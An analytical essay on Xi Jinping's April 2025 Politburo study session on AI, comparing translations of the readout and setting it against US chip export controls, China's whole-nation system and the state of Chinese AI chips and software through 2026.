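# Xi Jinping's April 2025 Politburo speech on AI: self-reliance, chips and the whole-nation system

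## What Xi said on 25 April 2025, and the US restrictions in force that day

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) to the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Party officials. He said China should master high-end chips and foundational software, use the whole country's resources to do it, and put AI to work throughout industry. High-end chips are the advanced processors and attached memory that developers use to train and run large AI models. Foundational software is the layer beneath applications: operating systems, compilers, programming libraries and the frameworks engineers use to build models.

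China relied on foreign suppliers for many of its high-end chips and much of its basic software, and the United States had been cutting off its access to the most advanced hardware since October 2022. Observers abroad therefore read the speech closely, even though it was about domestic industrial policy. Analysts still disagree about whether Xi was responding to Washington or repeating older policy, and whether state mobilisation can close the gap in chips. They also disagree about whether his goal is to put AI into wide use or to build the most advanced systems.

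### The study session

Xi spoke at a Politburo study session, a regular meeting at which an expert lectures on one subject and Xi then speaks on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the official summary into English as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). According to the translator's notes, study sessions under Xi are held roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting. Only one earlier session, in October 2018, had dealt with AI.

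According to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, these meetings last about two hours, and the lecture fills most of that time. Party staff choose the lecturer and work with them on the text until it fits the leader's priorities, holding as many as three dress rehearsals. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months.

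A session therefore tells officials where Xi stands on a subject, but it is a poor place to look for new policy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who commented on the speech in Webster and Loke's *Forum*, says Xi uses the sessions to signal his preferences to both an industry and the bureaucracy. The signal sometimes has visible effects. ChinaTalk cites a 2019 session on blockchain, which the industry ministry quoted two years later in its guidance on that technology. A July 2023 session on military governance came a few months before a purge of generals.

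Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and formerly its president, gave the lecture on 25 April. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, and has moved towards robotics and industrial automation. He served as a chief scientist in the 863 Program, a long-running state technology programme, and led the creation of one of China's first undergraduate majors in AI. As early as 2016 he was calling for basic research and applied work to be pursued together, "grabbing with both hands" in ChinaTalk's translation.

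Helen Toner of CSET, also writing in the *Forum*, took the choice of Zheng as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in large language models and similar recent developments. The choice is weak evidence for that, because Zheng's lecture is not public and a vision researcher can also talk about language models.

### How much of the speech is public

The public knows Xi's remarks only from a readout, the official summary of a closed meeting, which the state news agency Xinhua issued on 26 April. It has eight short paragraphs in Chinese, most of them paraphrase introduced by "Xi Jinping stressed" or "Xi Jinping pointed out". Readers cannot tell what Xinhua's editors left out or what tone Xi used.

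No text of the speech fuller than the readout has turned up, either in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, or in an official collection. *Qiushi* does sometimes print fuller texts of such speeches later. In 2026 it printed Xi's speech to the 24th study session as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), in the first person and beginning "Today we are holding the 24th group study session". The next issue carried excerpts from Xi's remarks on education, science and talent between December 2012 and April 2026, according to Xinhua's *第12期《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章* (2026) ("*Qiushi* no. 12 publishes an important article by General Secretary Xi Jinping"). That period includes the AI speech, so the excerpts may contain a line or two of it. Xinhua's own writers used the readout's wording when they quoted the speech in July 2026, in Wang and Zhang's *学习手记丨习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理*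 (2026) ("Study notes: General Secretary Xi Jinping guides the development and governance of AI").

### The development passages

The readout's opening sentence contains three slogans. China is to use the advantages of the "new-type whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), meaning Party-led mobilisation of state bodies, firms, universities and finance behind chosen technologies, with a role for markets. It is also to hold to self-reliance (自立自强), the Party's term for being able to develop and make key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers, and to give prominence to applications (突出应用导向). The headline includes only the last two slogans, and the whole-nation system isn't mentioned again in the text. William Zheng nevertheless built his *South China Morning Post* report, *China to harness nation’s resources to AI self-reliance ambitions*, around it.

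Xi then said that China's overall strength in AI had made a "systematic" leap, but that there were still shortcomings and weak points (短板弱项) in basic theory and key core technologies. He said China had to face up to the gaps and work twice as hard.

CSET's English translation of the speech omits the sentence in which Xi admitted shortcomings and said where the gaps were. It goes straight from the leap in strength to the need to "face disparities head-on", with no note to explain the jump. The sentence appears in the Chinese text, for instance in the copy on the Zhejiang Department of Transport's website, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调* ("Xi Jinping stresses at the 20th Politburo study session"). It is also in the side-by-side translation from CSIS, a Washington research institute, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, and in Xinhua's own English version, *Xi urges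 promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). The omission is most likely a slip, though the translator may have worked from a different copy.

Xi said that to get ahead in AI, China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He then turned to chips and software, saying the country must "concentrate forces" on conquering (攻克, a verb also used of taking a fortress) core technologies such as high-end chips and foundational software. China is to use these to build an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software system whose parts run in coordination. In Chinese policy language, technology is independent and controllable when no foreign government or company can cut it off or interfere with it. Coordination matters because a new processor is of little use to a model developer until someone has written compilers and libraries for it, so Xi was asking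 for chips and software to be developed together. He ended the same paragraph by calling for AI to change how researchers work and so speed up discovery in every field.

Xi then listed four of China's strengths: abundant data, a complete industrial system, a broad range of places to apply AI, and a huge market. All four help China use and sell AI, but none is a strength in making chips, which fits with the weaknesses he admitted a few lines earlier. He wanted research and industry to merge more closely through an innovation system in which companies lead and universities, research institutes and users take part (企业主导的产学研用协同创新体系). This system is meant to modernise old industries and open up new ones. The readout is brief on computing and data. China is to plan the building of computing infrastructure as a whole, and to develop, use and share more of its data.

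Xi then named intellectual property, taxes and public spending, government procurement and the opening of facilities as policy tools the state should use together, and he asked for better financing of technology. He called for AI to be taught at every stage of education, with general instruction for the wider public, and for researchers to get better support, careers and methods of evaluation. These passages contain no budget, deadline or performance target for a chip, so officials have a direction but very little to measure progress by.

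The last two paragraphs cover AI's risks and international cooperation, especially with developing countries. To address the risks, Xi wanted laws and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

English readers meet these phrases in several versions, and the differences can mislead.

| Chinese | CSET | CSIS | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| 新型举国体制 | new structure for leveraging national capabilities | new national system | new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide |
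| 自立自强 | being self-reliant | self-reliance and self-improvement | self-reliance and strength |
| 突出应用导向 | be strongly oriented toward applications | highlight application-oriented approaches | prioritize practical application |
| 基础软件 | foundational software | basic software | basic software |
| 自主可控 | autonomously controllable | autonomous, controllable | autonomous, controllable |
| 企业主导 | led by enterprises | industry-led | enterprise-led |

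"New national system" is the weakest of these, since it drops the idea of mobilisation (举国 means "the whole country"). Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, prefers "new whole-of-nation" in the *Forum*. Its editor, Graham Webster, also objects to "autonomous". He translates 自主 as "independent" or "indigenous" because, he argues, the phrase clearly refers to freedom from problematic foreign dependencies. In English, "autonomous" next to "AI" also suggests a machine that acts on its own, which is not what Xi meant. The phrase 做好科技金融文章 (to "do the essay" of technology finance) is an idiom for getting technology finance right, but CSET has Xi asking officials to do a good job of "writing S&T financing documents".

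The readout doesn't mention any country, company or sanction. Xi spoke of gaps without specifying who is ahead. Reporters added the rivalry that appeared in the foreign coverage. William Zheng wrote that China was seeking to overtake the United States, and Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, set the speech against US sanctions and the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap reasoning model drew worldwide attention that January. Toner noticed that the readout also doesn't mention generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

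### The US restrictions up to that day

The unmentioned restrictions came mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. A BIS rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and BIS said it would normally refuse one. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more for computing power (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The A100 and H100 from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, met both conditions. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American tools or software, so China could not avoid it by ordering equivalents from Taiwan.

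The same rule also targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It barred the unlicensed supply of American equipment to Chinese factories producing advanced memory or logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. American citizens and residents could no longer help such factories. Two months earlier, BIS had restricted software for designing the next generation of transistors.

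Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power but had slower links between chips. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both products under the restrictions. It also added a measure of computing power per unit of chip area, so that companies could not avoid the limit by selling many small chips in place of one large one, and extended the licence requirement to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored a little under 2,400 for total computing power, against nearly 16,000 for the H100, but moved data in and out of memory faster. This made the H20 poor for training large models but rather good for running trained ones.

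On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. It also added controls on 24 types of chip-making equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more entities, most of them Chinese, on its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

The controls applied to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could generally still rent computing time on Nvidia hardware in a data centre abroad.

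The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS published in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have reduced the supply of such data centres. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, though eighteen allies and partners were largely exempt. Most other countries faced a cap on how many chips they could import. The framework also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The US already blocked direct sales of the best chips to China, so the framework would have affected Chinese companies through third countries, where they could rent computing power or obtain smuggled chips. The framework was not yet binding when Xi spoke. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind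 it.

The newest restriction, imposed sixteen days before the study session, cut off the H20, the best Nvidia AI chip that Chinese customers could still buy legally. In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission dated 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that on 9 April the government had told it to obtain a licence before selling the H20, or any chip with equivalent memory or link speeds, to China. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use, which suggests that it did not count on getting licences soon. If Party staff spent as long preparing the study session as the 2013 lecturer described, they had chosen AI as the subject well before the H20 restriction.

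## Was the speech an answer to Washington or a restatement of older policy?

Washington had been tightening its controls for two and a half years before the H20 restriction. Paul Triolo, writing in Webster and Loke's *Forum*, calls the passage on chips and foundational software "a direct response" to the threat of falling behind in AI, which Chinese leaders probably see as existential. He singles out the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have given Washington a veto over where anyone built or used advanced AI.

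His best evidence is that Xi named high-end chips, which the US was withholding. A government with secure suppliers also has little reason to demand an "independent and controllable" system. Software fits his argument less well, since US rules covered programs for designing chips but not operating systems or AI frameworks. The Diffusion Framework also worked mainly through third countries, so a passage about domestic technology would be an odd response to it.

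Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, called the same passage bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company whose AI chips compete with Nvidia's. He saw the session as more evidence that the two countries had reached "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, however much the US might relax its controls. His claim is more about where the policy leads than what caused it. But if he is right, Chinese policy no longer depends on any one American rule, so it is hard to call the speech an answer to the latest one.

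Helen Toner was struck by how little the message had changed even though the technology had changed so much. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* also describes the priorities as "not-so-new", and reports that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong quickly held special meetings to show they were following them. Kevin Neville, another contributor to the *Forum*, thought the speech echoed the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council issued on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). He also noticed more urgency than before, which he attributed partly to US chip controls.

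ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor calls DeepSeek the "obvious answer" to why the session came when it did. If Party staff started organising it in January 2025, a few months of preparation would bring them to late April. ChinaTalk also points to a longer pattern. The session came about two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, and the 2018 session came about as long after AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. (ChinaTalk dates that match to November 2016, but it took place in March, so the gaps are 29 and 31 months.) Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) also credits DeepSeek with pushing AI to the top of the technology agenda. Trivium, a research firm, expected a wave of government support and warned that local officials would back weak local companies for fear of missing out.

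DeepSeek's model had just impressed the world, which gave the Politburo a good reason to meet about AI when it did. That success does not explain why Xi talked about shortcomings in core technologies at the meeting.

### The 2018 and 2025 readouts compared

Toner's reading is the easiest to check, because Xinhua also published a readout of the first AI session, on 31 October 2018. The table compares DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of that readout with the 2025 readout.

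| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI | a "strategic technology" in a new industrial revolution | the same |
| Research | breakthroughs in theories, methods, tools and systems | breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools |
| Core technologies | to be "firmly grasped in our own hands" | high-end chips and foundational software, in an independent and controllable system |
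| China's strengths | data and the size of the market | data, the market, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI |
| Direction of research | "guided by demand and driven by the market" | prominence for applications, with companies in the lead |
| Organisation | stronger leadership, planning and coordination | the new-type whole-nation system and self-reliance |
| Public services | health, elder care, smart cities, public security and more | no mention |

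Toner is right about most of this. Xi's view of what AI is for and his worry about weak basic research changed little after large language models arrived. ChinaTalk found the same continuity, though it noted that applications had moved up into the headline.

The row on core technologies shows Xi becoming more specific. He had wanted China to control them in 2018 too, and officials would have known that this included chips. That year *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper close to the science ministry, ran a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that other countries controlled, including semiconductors, lithography machines and operating systems, as Cheung (2025) recounts in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*. But Xinhua's 2018 readout doesn't mention chips, self-reliance or the whole-nation system. In 2025 Xi called for all three,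 and the long 2018 passage on using AI in public services was gone.

The similarities don't show that Washington was irrelevant, because the 2018 session also took place under American pressure. It followed a Politburo meeting on the economy under US trade pressure, according to *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018* (Gitter, Bowie and Callan, 2018). The South China Morning Post reported Xi's remarks that day in the context of US allegations of intellectual property theft.

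Party policy already supported company-led innovation before Xi's April 2025 speech. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* presents the session as the first time the top leadership had explicitly endorsed giving capable companies more responsibility for innovation, a job that had traditionally gone to universities and state institutes. But in 2020 the Party's proposals for the 2021–25 plan called for strengthening the "dominant role of enterprises in innovation", according to Xinhua's *China to promote innovation capacity of enterprises* (2020). Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2022 then promised "closer enterprise-led collaboration" with universities and research institutes, in the English text published by the Beijing Municipal Government (2022). In April 2025 Xi applied this policy to AI and added users to the list of partners.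 The Party kept the policy in its recommendations for the 2026–30 plan, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Enterprises' Principal Role Reinforced in Innovation* (2026).

### Where the whole-nation system comes from

The whole-nation system was new to the AI readout, but it comes from the nuclear weapons programme of the 1960s. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a Central Special Commission that the Party created in 1962, after China's split with the Soviet Union. Premier Zhou Enlai ran the commission, which coordinated 26 ministries and 900 organisations and could claim the best people and materials in the country. Between 1964 and 1970, China tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb and put a satellite into orbit. The effort became known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and officials still hold it up as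 a model.

China's leaders set up similar bodies twice more before Xi, after the Western sanctions of 1989 and after the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Each time they were reacting to a foreign threat, and after 1962 and 1989 the threat included losing access to foreign technology.

The "new-type" version of the whole-nation system began as a way to run civilian projects in a market economy. In 2006 the government launched 16 "megaprojects", which produced results including the BeiDou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. Science ministry officials held a seminar on the "new-type whole-nation system" for these projects in 2011, and the Party and government used the term in a joint document in 2012. Xi took it up in 2015, in his explanation of the next five-year plan.

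In 2016 Xi told China's leading scientists and engineers that the ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things" was the country's greatest advantage and a "magic weapon", in Cheung's translation. At a cybersecurity conference the same year, he called for self-reliance in core digital technologies, as Groenewegen-Lau notes in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024).

The Party gave the whole-nation system higher official status as relations with Washington worsened. In October 2019 the Party's Central Committee made the system an official objective, the same year the US barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. In September 2022 a Party commission chaired by Xi adopted a resolution on improving it. In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct it. Naughton and colleagues describe the commission as the fourth version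 of the 1962 body and the headquarters of China's response to American sanctions.

These dates settle much of the dispute. The name of the system and Xi's call for self-reliance in core technologies both predate the 2019 Huawei listing and the American campaign, begun in 2018, to stop the Netherlands from selling its most advanced chip-making machines to China. The 2019 decision came after both the listing and the start of the campaign. The September 2022 resolution came a month before the first broad controls on AI chips, and the new commission followed five months after the controls. However, Naughton and colleagues date the start of the formal redesign to 2018. The substance of the development passages does not depend on the Diffusion Framework or the H20 restriction.

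Washington gave Xi reasons to raise the priority of an existing policy and, by 2025, to apply it to AI chips by name. Triolo and Toner differ more in tone than in substance. The older policy was meant for surviving foreign embargoes, so restating it in April 2025 was also a response to one.

### How a chip project moves through the system

Under the 2022 resolution, the market has the "decisive role" in allocating resources, and the government is supposed to make better use of its own role. In practice the government picks a target, usually a finished product, and makes one organisation responsible for reaching it. That organisation leads a consortium of companies, laboratories and universities. Most of the details are classified, so outsiders can't follow any project from start to finish.

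Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret effort in Shenzhen to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

Self-sufficiency in chips is among Xi's highest priorities. The government wants the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, although people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The project is part of a chip strategy run by Ding Xuexiang, who trained as a materials scientist and spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. Ding heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sets national research tasks. The science ministry provides its staff.

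Ministries then turn priorities into assignments. This step is easier to see in Naughton and colleagues' case study, a less secret project on radio-frequency devices made from gallium nitride, a semiconductor that copes well with high power and heat. The industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies put the devices on a list of 16 priority products for 2022. A centre belonging to the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group leads the work, with 21 participants. Eleven are companies, and only two of those are private.

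The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which is state-backed and buys stakes in chip companies, is the largest of several sources of money for chip projects. It started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, raised another 204 billion in 2019, and opened a third round of 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. Reuters does not link the fund to the EUV project, but it found public money going to the people who do such work. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home.

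Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes whose thousands of engineers carry out the EUV work. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun worked out how to bring the ultraviolet light into the machine's optical system. About 100 recent graduates take lithography machines apart and rebuild them. A camera films each graduate's desk, and they earn a bonus when they reassemble a part. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress.

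Finally, makers of domestic processors and operating systems need customers who will buy the first versions, which are usually worse than the foreign product, and report the faults. Government offices and state-owned companies can do this, which is why government procurement, one of the tools Xi listed in April 2025, matters to chips. Lithography machines have a narrower market because only chip factories use them.

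This differs from Mao's version in several ways. Officials now publish some technical problems and invite anyone to bid to solve them, a method called 揭榜挂帅 (roughly, "answering the posted notice and taking command"). The Chang'e-4 mission to the far side of the moon accepted research bids from outside the space industry. The state also wants private investment to cover some of the cost, and its targets have grown from a few weapons to dozens of technologies.

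Groenewegen-Lau argues that around 50 priority technologies, the number that Naughton and two co-authors identified, are too many for any real concentration of effort. He found no clear ranking in data on research funding, investment, publications or patents, and no public list of who is in charge of what. A secret list could exist, and the Shenzhen project suggests that Beijing can concentrate its efforts when it wants to. Li Zhe, a researcher at a Chinese science policy academy whom Naughton and colleagues cite, considers the whole-nation system generally unsuitable for innovation driven by market competition and for open-ended basic research. By that standard, it suits lithography, where engineers know that the machine can be built, much better than it suits the invention of new AI models.

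Kristy Loke and Matthew Johnson describe the balance between state and market differently. Loke says the whole-nation approach combines strong state support with an acknowledgement that the market, not the government, can effectively deliver core breakthroughs. She expects the state to play a "pivotal but measured role". Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, emphasizes central command. Xi and the Central Committee choose the missions, and ministries, companies and universities must all work toward them. He accepts that markets help allocate money and talent, but within a direction the Party has already set.

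The evidence on chips favours Johnson. State-owned companies lead the two dozen central-level consortia that Cheung counts, private firms are a small minority in the gallium nitride project, and even Huawei, which is not state-owned, coordinates the EUV work on the government's behalf. Loke's description fits AI models better. DeepSeek developed outside any such consortium, and she points out that its success did not lead Beijing to change its approach.

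### What Xi said in 2026

In February 2026, on his first domestic inspection tour of the year, Xi visited an information technology park in Beijing and again called self-reliance in science and technology the "key" to building a great modern country, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026). The same article repeats his warning that China cannot ask for, buy or beg for core technologies.

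Xi went into more detail at a national science conference on 8 July. In the full Chinese text of that speech, he credits the new-type whole-nation system by name with giving China experience in organising large research efforts. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits this remark. He asked for major projects in fields including AI and integrated circuits, and for stronger central Party leadership over science. He also repeated the 2025 slogan on applications word for word. *Xi calls for innovation system overhaul to beat China's global tech rivals* (Liang, 2026) reports that he tied all this to intensifying global competition.

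Xi was more open about the costs than he had been in 2025. China's research and development spending had reached 2.8% of its economy, above the average for the OECD group of mostly rich countries for the first time, but he said some of it was wasted or duplicated. He told local governments to stop blindly chasing fashionable fields, which is roughly what Trivium had feared they would do after the Politburo session.

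Nine days later, Xi addressed a foreign audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his keynote, he praised open source and international cooperation and described China's own AI policy without mentioning self-reliance (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He credited that policy to "an efficient market and a well-functioning government", which is close to the 2022 resolution's account of what is new about the whole-nation system. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about US export controls, though he did not name the United States.

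## Can China make its own AI chips and software under US restrictions?

Xi credits the whole-nation system with good results, but people in the chip industry disagree about what it can achieve in AI chips. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) describes two positions in its survey of Chinese writing on the subject for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne.

On one view, US restrictions work because they apply at a few bottlenecks, above all lithography machines and chip design software. Nvidia, ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, also depend on each other's advances, so a Chinese rival has to catch up with all of them while they keep improving.

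The opposing view is that state support, national determination and a huge home market will close the gap, as they did in electric cars. Restrictions may even help, because they force Chinese companies to buy from one another. An analyst at a Shenzhen trade body, writing under the name Fei Junzi, calls the effect "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration".

Both camps cite China's failure to meet its chip targets under Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015. Chips are the only one of the plan's ten priority industries where the government missed its targets. The first camp attributes this to the restrictions, while the second says China needs more time. The miss can't show which camp is right, because advanced chips would have been very hard to make even without an embargo.

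### Moves on both sides since the speech

In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the AI Diffusion Framework and warned that Huawei's AI chips probably fell under US export rules because American technology had gone into them. Anyone using the chips, anywhere, might be breaking US law. Wang Ning, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, argued that the US aim had shifted from denying China technology to undermining the market for Chinese chips. Later that month, the US government restricted sales of electronic design automation software to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and check a chip's billions of transistors.

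Washington reversed much of this in July. It lifted the EDA ban when China agreed to speed up shipments of rare earths, and it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in a deal that gave the US government 15% of the company's revenue from China. But in August it tightened controls on equipment for chip factories in China.

The larger concession was the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that from 15 January 2026 BIS would judge licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them as it had before. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to show that the computing power they sent to China and Macau would not exceed half of what they shipped to American customers. The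 Federal Register text also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment.

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Framework, some exporters may have assumed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy advanced chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) reports suspicions that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, reached Chinese companies through countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to those subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

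On 19 November 2026 the US extended its chip controls to rented computing, which it had mostly left unrestricted. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give Chinese companies more than 12 million points of computing power on the US scale. That is about 750 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework. BIS (2026) described the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipments.

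Meanwhile, Chinese officials were closing their own market. In the summer of 2025 they told publicly owned data centres to buy half their chips from domestic producers, extending a policy that Shanghai had tried first. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. In September it told large technology companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip designed for China, and the market regulator advanced an antitrust case against Nvidia. In November, according to people who spoke to Reuters, officials barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres and ordered sites less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed.

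On 15 September 2026, China's industry ministry and state planning agency issued a plan for electronics manufacturing that puts "full-chain breakthroughs" in chips first among its priorities. According to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the chain runs from high-end processors and memory to equipment, materials and chip-design (EDA) software. The plan also supports clusters of hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Its headline targets for 2030 are 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) in revenue for the whole electronics sector and 3.5% of that revenue spent on research. China could meet both targets without producing a chip as good as Nvidia's.

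### What Beijing did when Washington loosened its rules

Events in the second half of 2025 suggest that Beijing would pursue domestic chips even if the US eased its restrictions. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia within weeks of the H20's return. They also barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres days after Xi and Donald Trump agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

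Chinese analysts cited by Duchâtel and colleagues had predicted that China would hold its course even if the restrictions eased. That is weak evidence by itself, since Chinese experts rarely express doubts about such a policy where foreigners can read them. The officials' conduct is better evidence. Zhang Xin, of a Beijing university, explains that conduct by saying that H20 sales could slow the switch to domestic chips for a while, and that buyers who came to rely on the H20 would be vulnerable if the US changed its policy again. The US did change its policy on rented computing in November 2026.

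Washington never offered its best chips, however, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to free trade in them. Beijing also gave up some of its leverage over rare earths to regain access to American chip design (EDA) software, which it would probably not have done if Chinese tools had been good enough. It seems to refuse foreign technology where it has a usable substitute and to bargain for the rest.

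### Chips, memory and tools in autumn 2026

Chinese AI chipmakers have quickly gained market share in China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19% of the market, which brought the five Chinese suppliers to 47%, compared with Nvidia's 34%. These figures count chips and don't measure how powerful each one is.

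Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that the company's Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) ("Head of Huawei"), though Huawei admitted that data on Nvidia's share was hard to collect. IDC's figures are more reliable than Xu's claim, at least up to June. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma Tong, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, says Huawei expects its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early.

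Making the chips is harder than designing them. Only one Chinese contract manufacturer, SMIC, can produce 7-nanometre-class processors, roughly what TSMC was making in 2018. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this capacity a more immediate constraint than design. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40% of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were usable, double the share a year before but well short of what Huawei wanted.

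SMIC is still improving. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that SMIC's newest process packs transistors more tightly than before but lags well behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argues that US sanctions have given SMIC a captive market, and reports that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that revenue rose 36.1% from a year earlier. Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to Ma Jingjing (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive singled out were power-management, speciality memory and controller chips. These are used in AI hardware but are not AI processors,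 so record sales are weak evidence that SMIC has solved its problems in making AI processors.

Memory may be the worse shortage. No Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer. CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary working memory, began mass production on a new platform in September 2026, but the first products it showed were a type used mostly in phones. By then, Chinese AI chipmakers had raised prices on new chips by as much as 50% in two months because foreign memory had become so expensive, according to *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* ("China raises AI chip prices by half in two months") (CNews, 2026).

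In September, Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a Beijing technology institute, listed the industry's weak points for Global Times, starting with lithography, then EDA software and high-end materials. The secret EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen has yet to make a working chip. Fei Junzi claims progress in design software for older processes but concedes that the US leads below 3 nanometres. Zhang says many Chinese products in other parts of the supply chain are usable but worse than the foreign versions.

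### Huawei's software and Nvidia's CUDA

Developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a set of tools and libraries that Nvidia has built up since 2007. Engineers know CUDA, and most published AI code is written for it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has far fewer users, so developers who switch to Huawei's Ascend chips must often rewrite the routines that do the heaviest calculations, then work out why the model runs slowly or gives slightly different answers.

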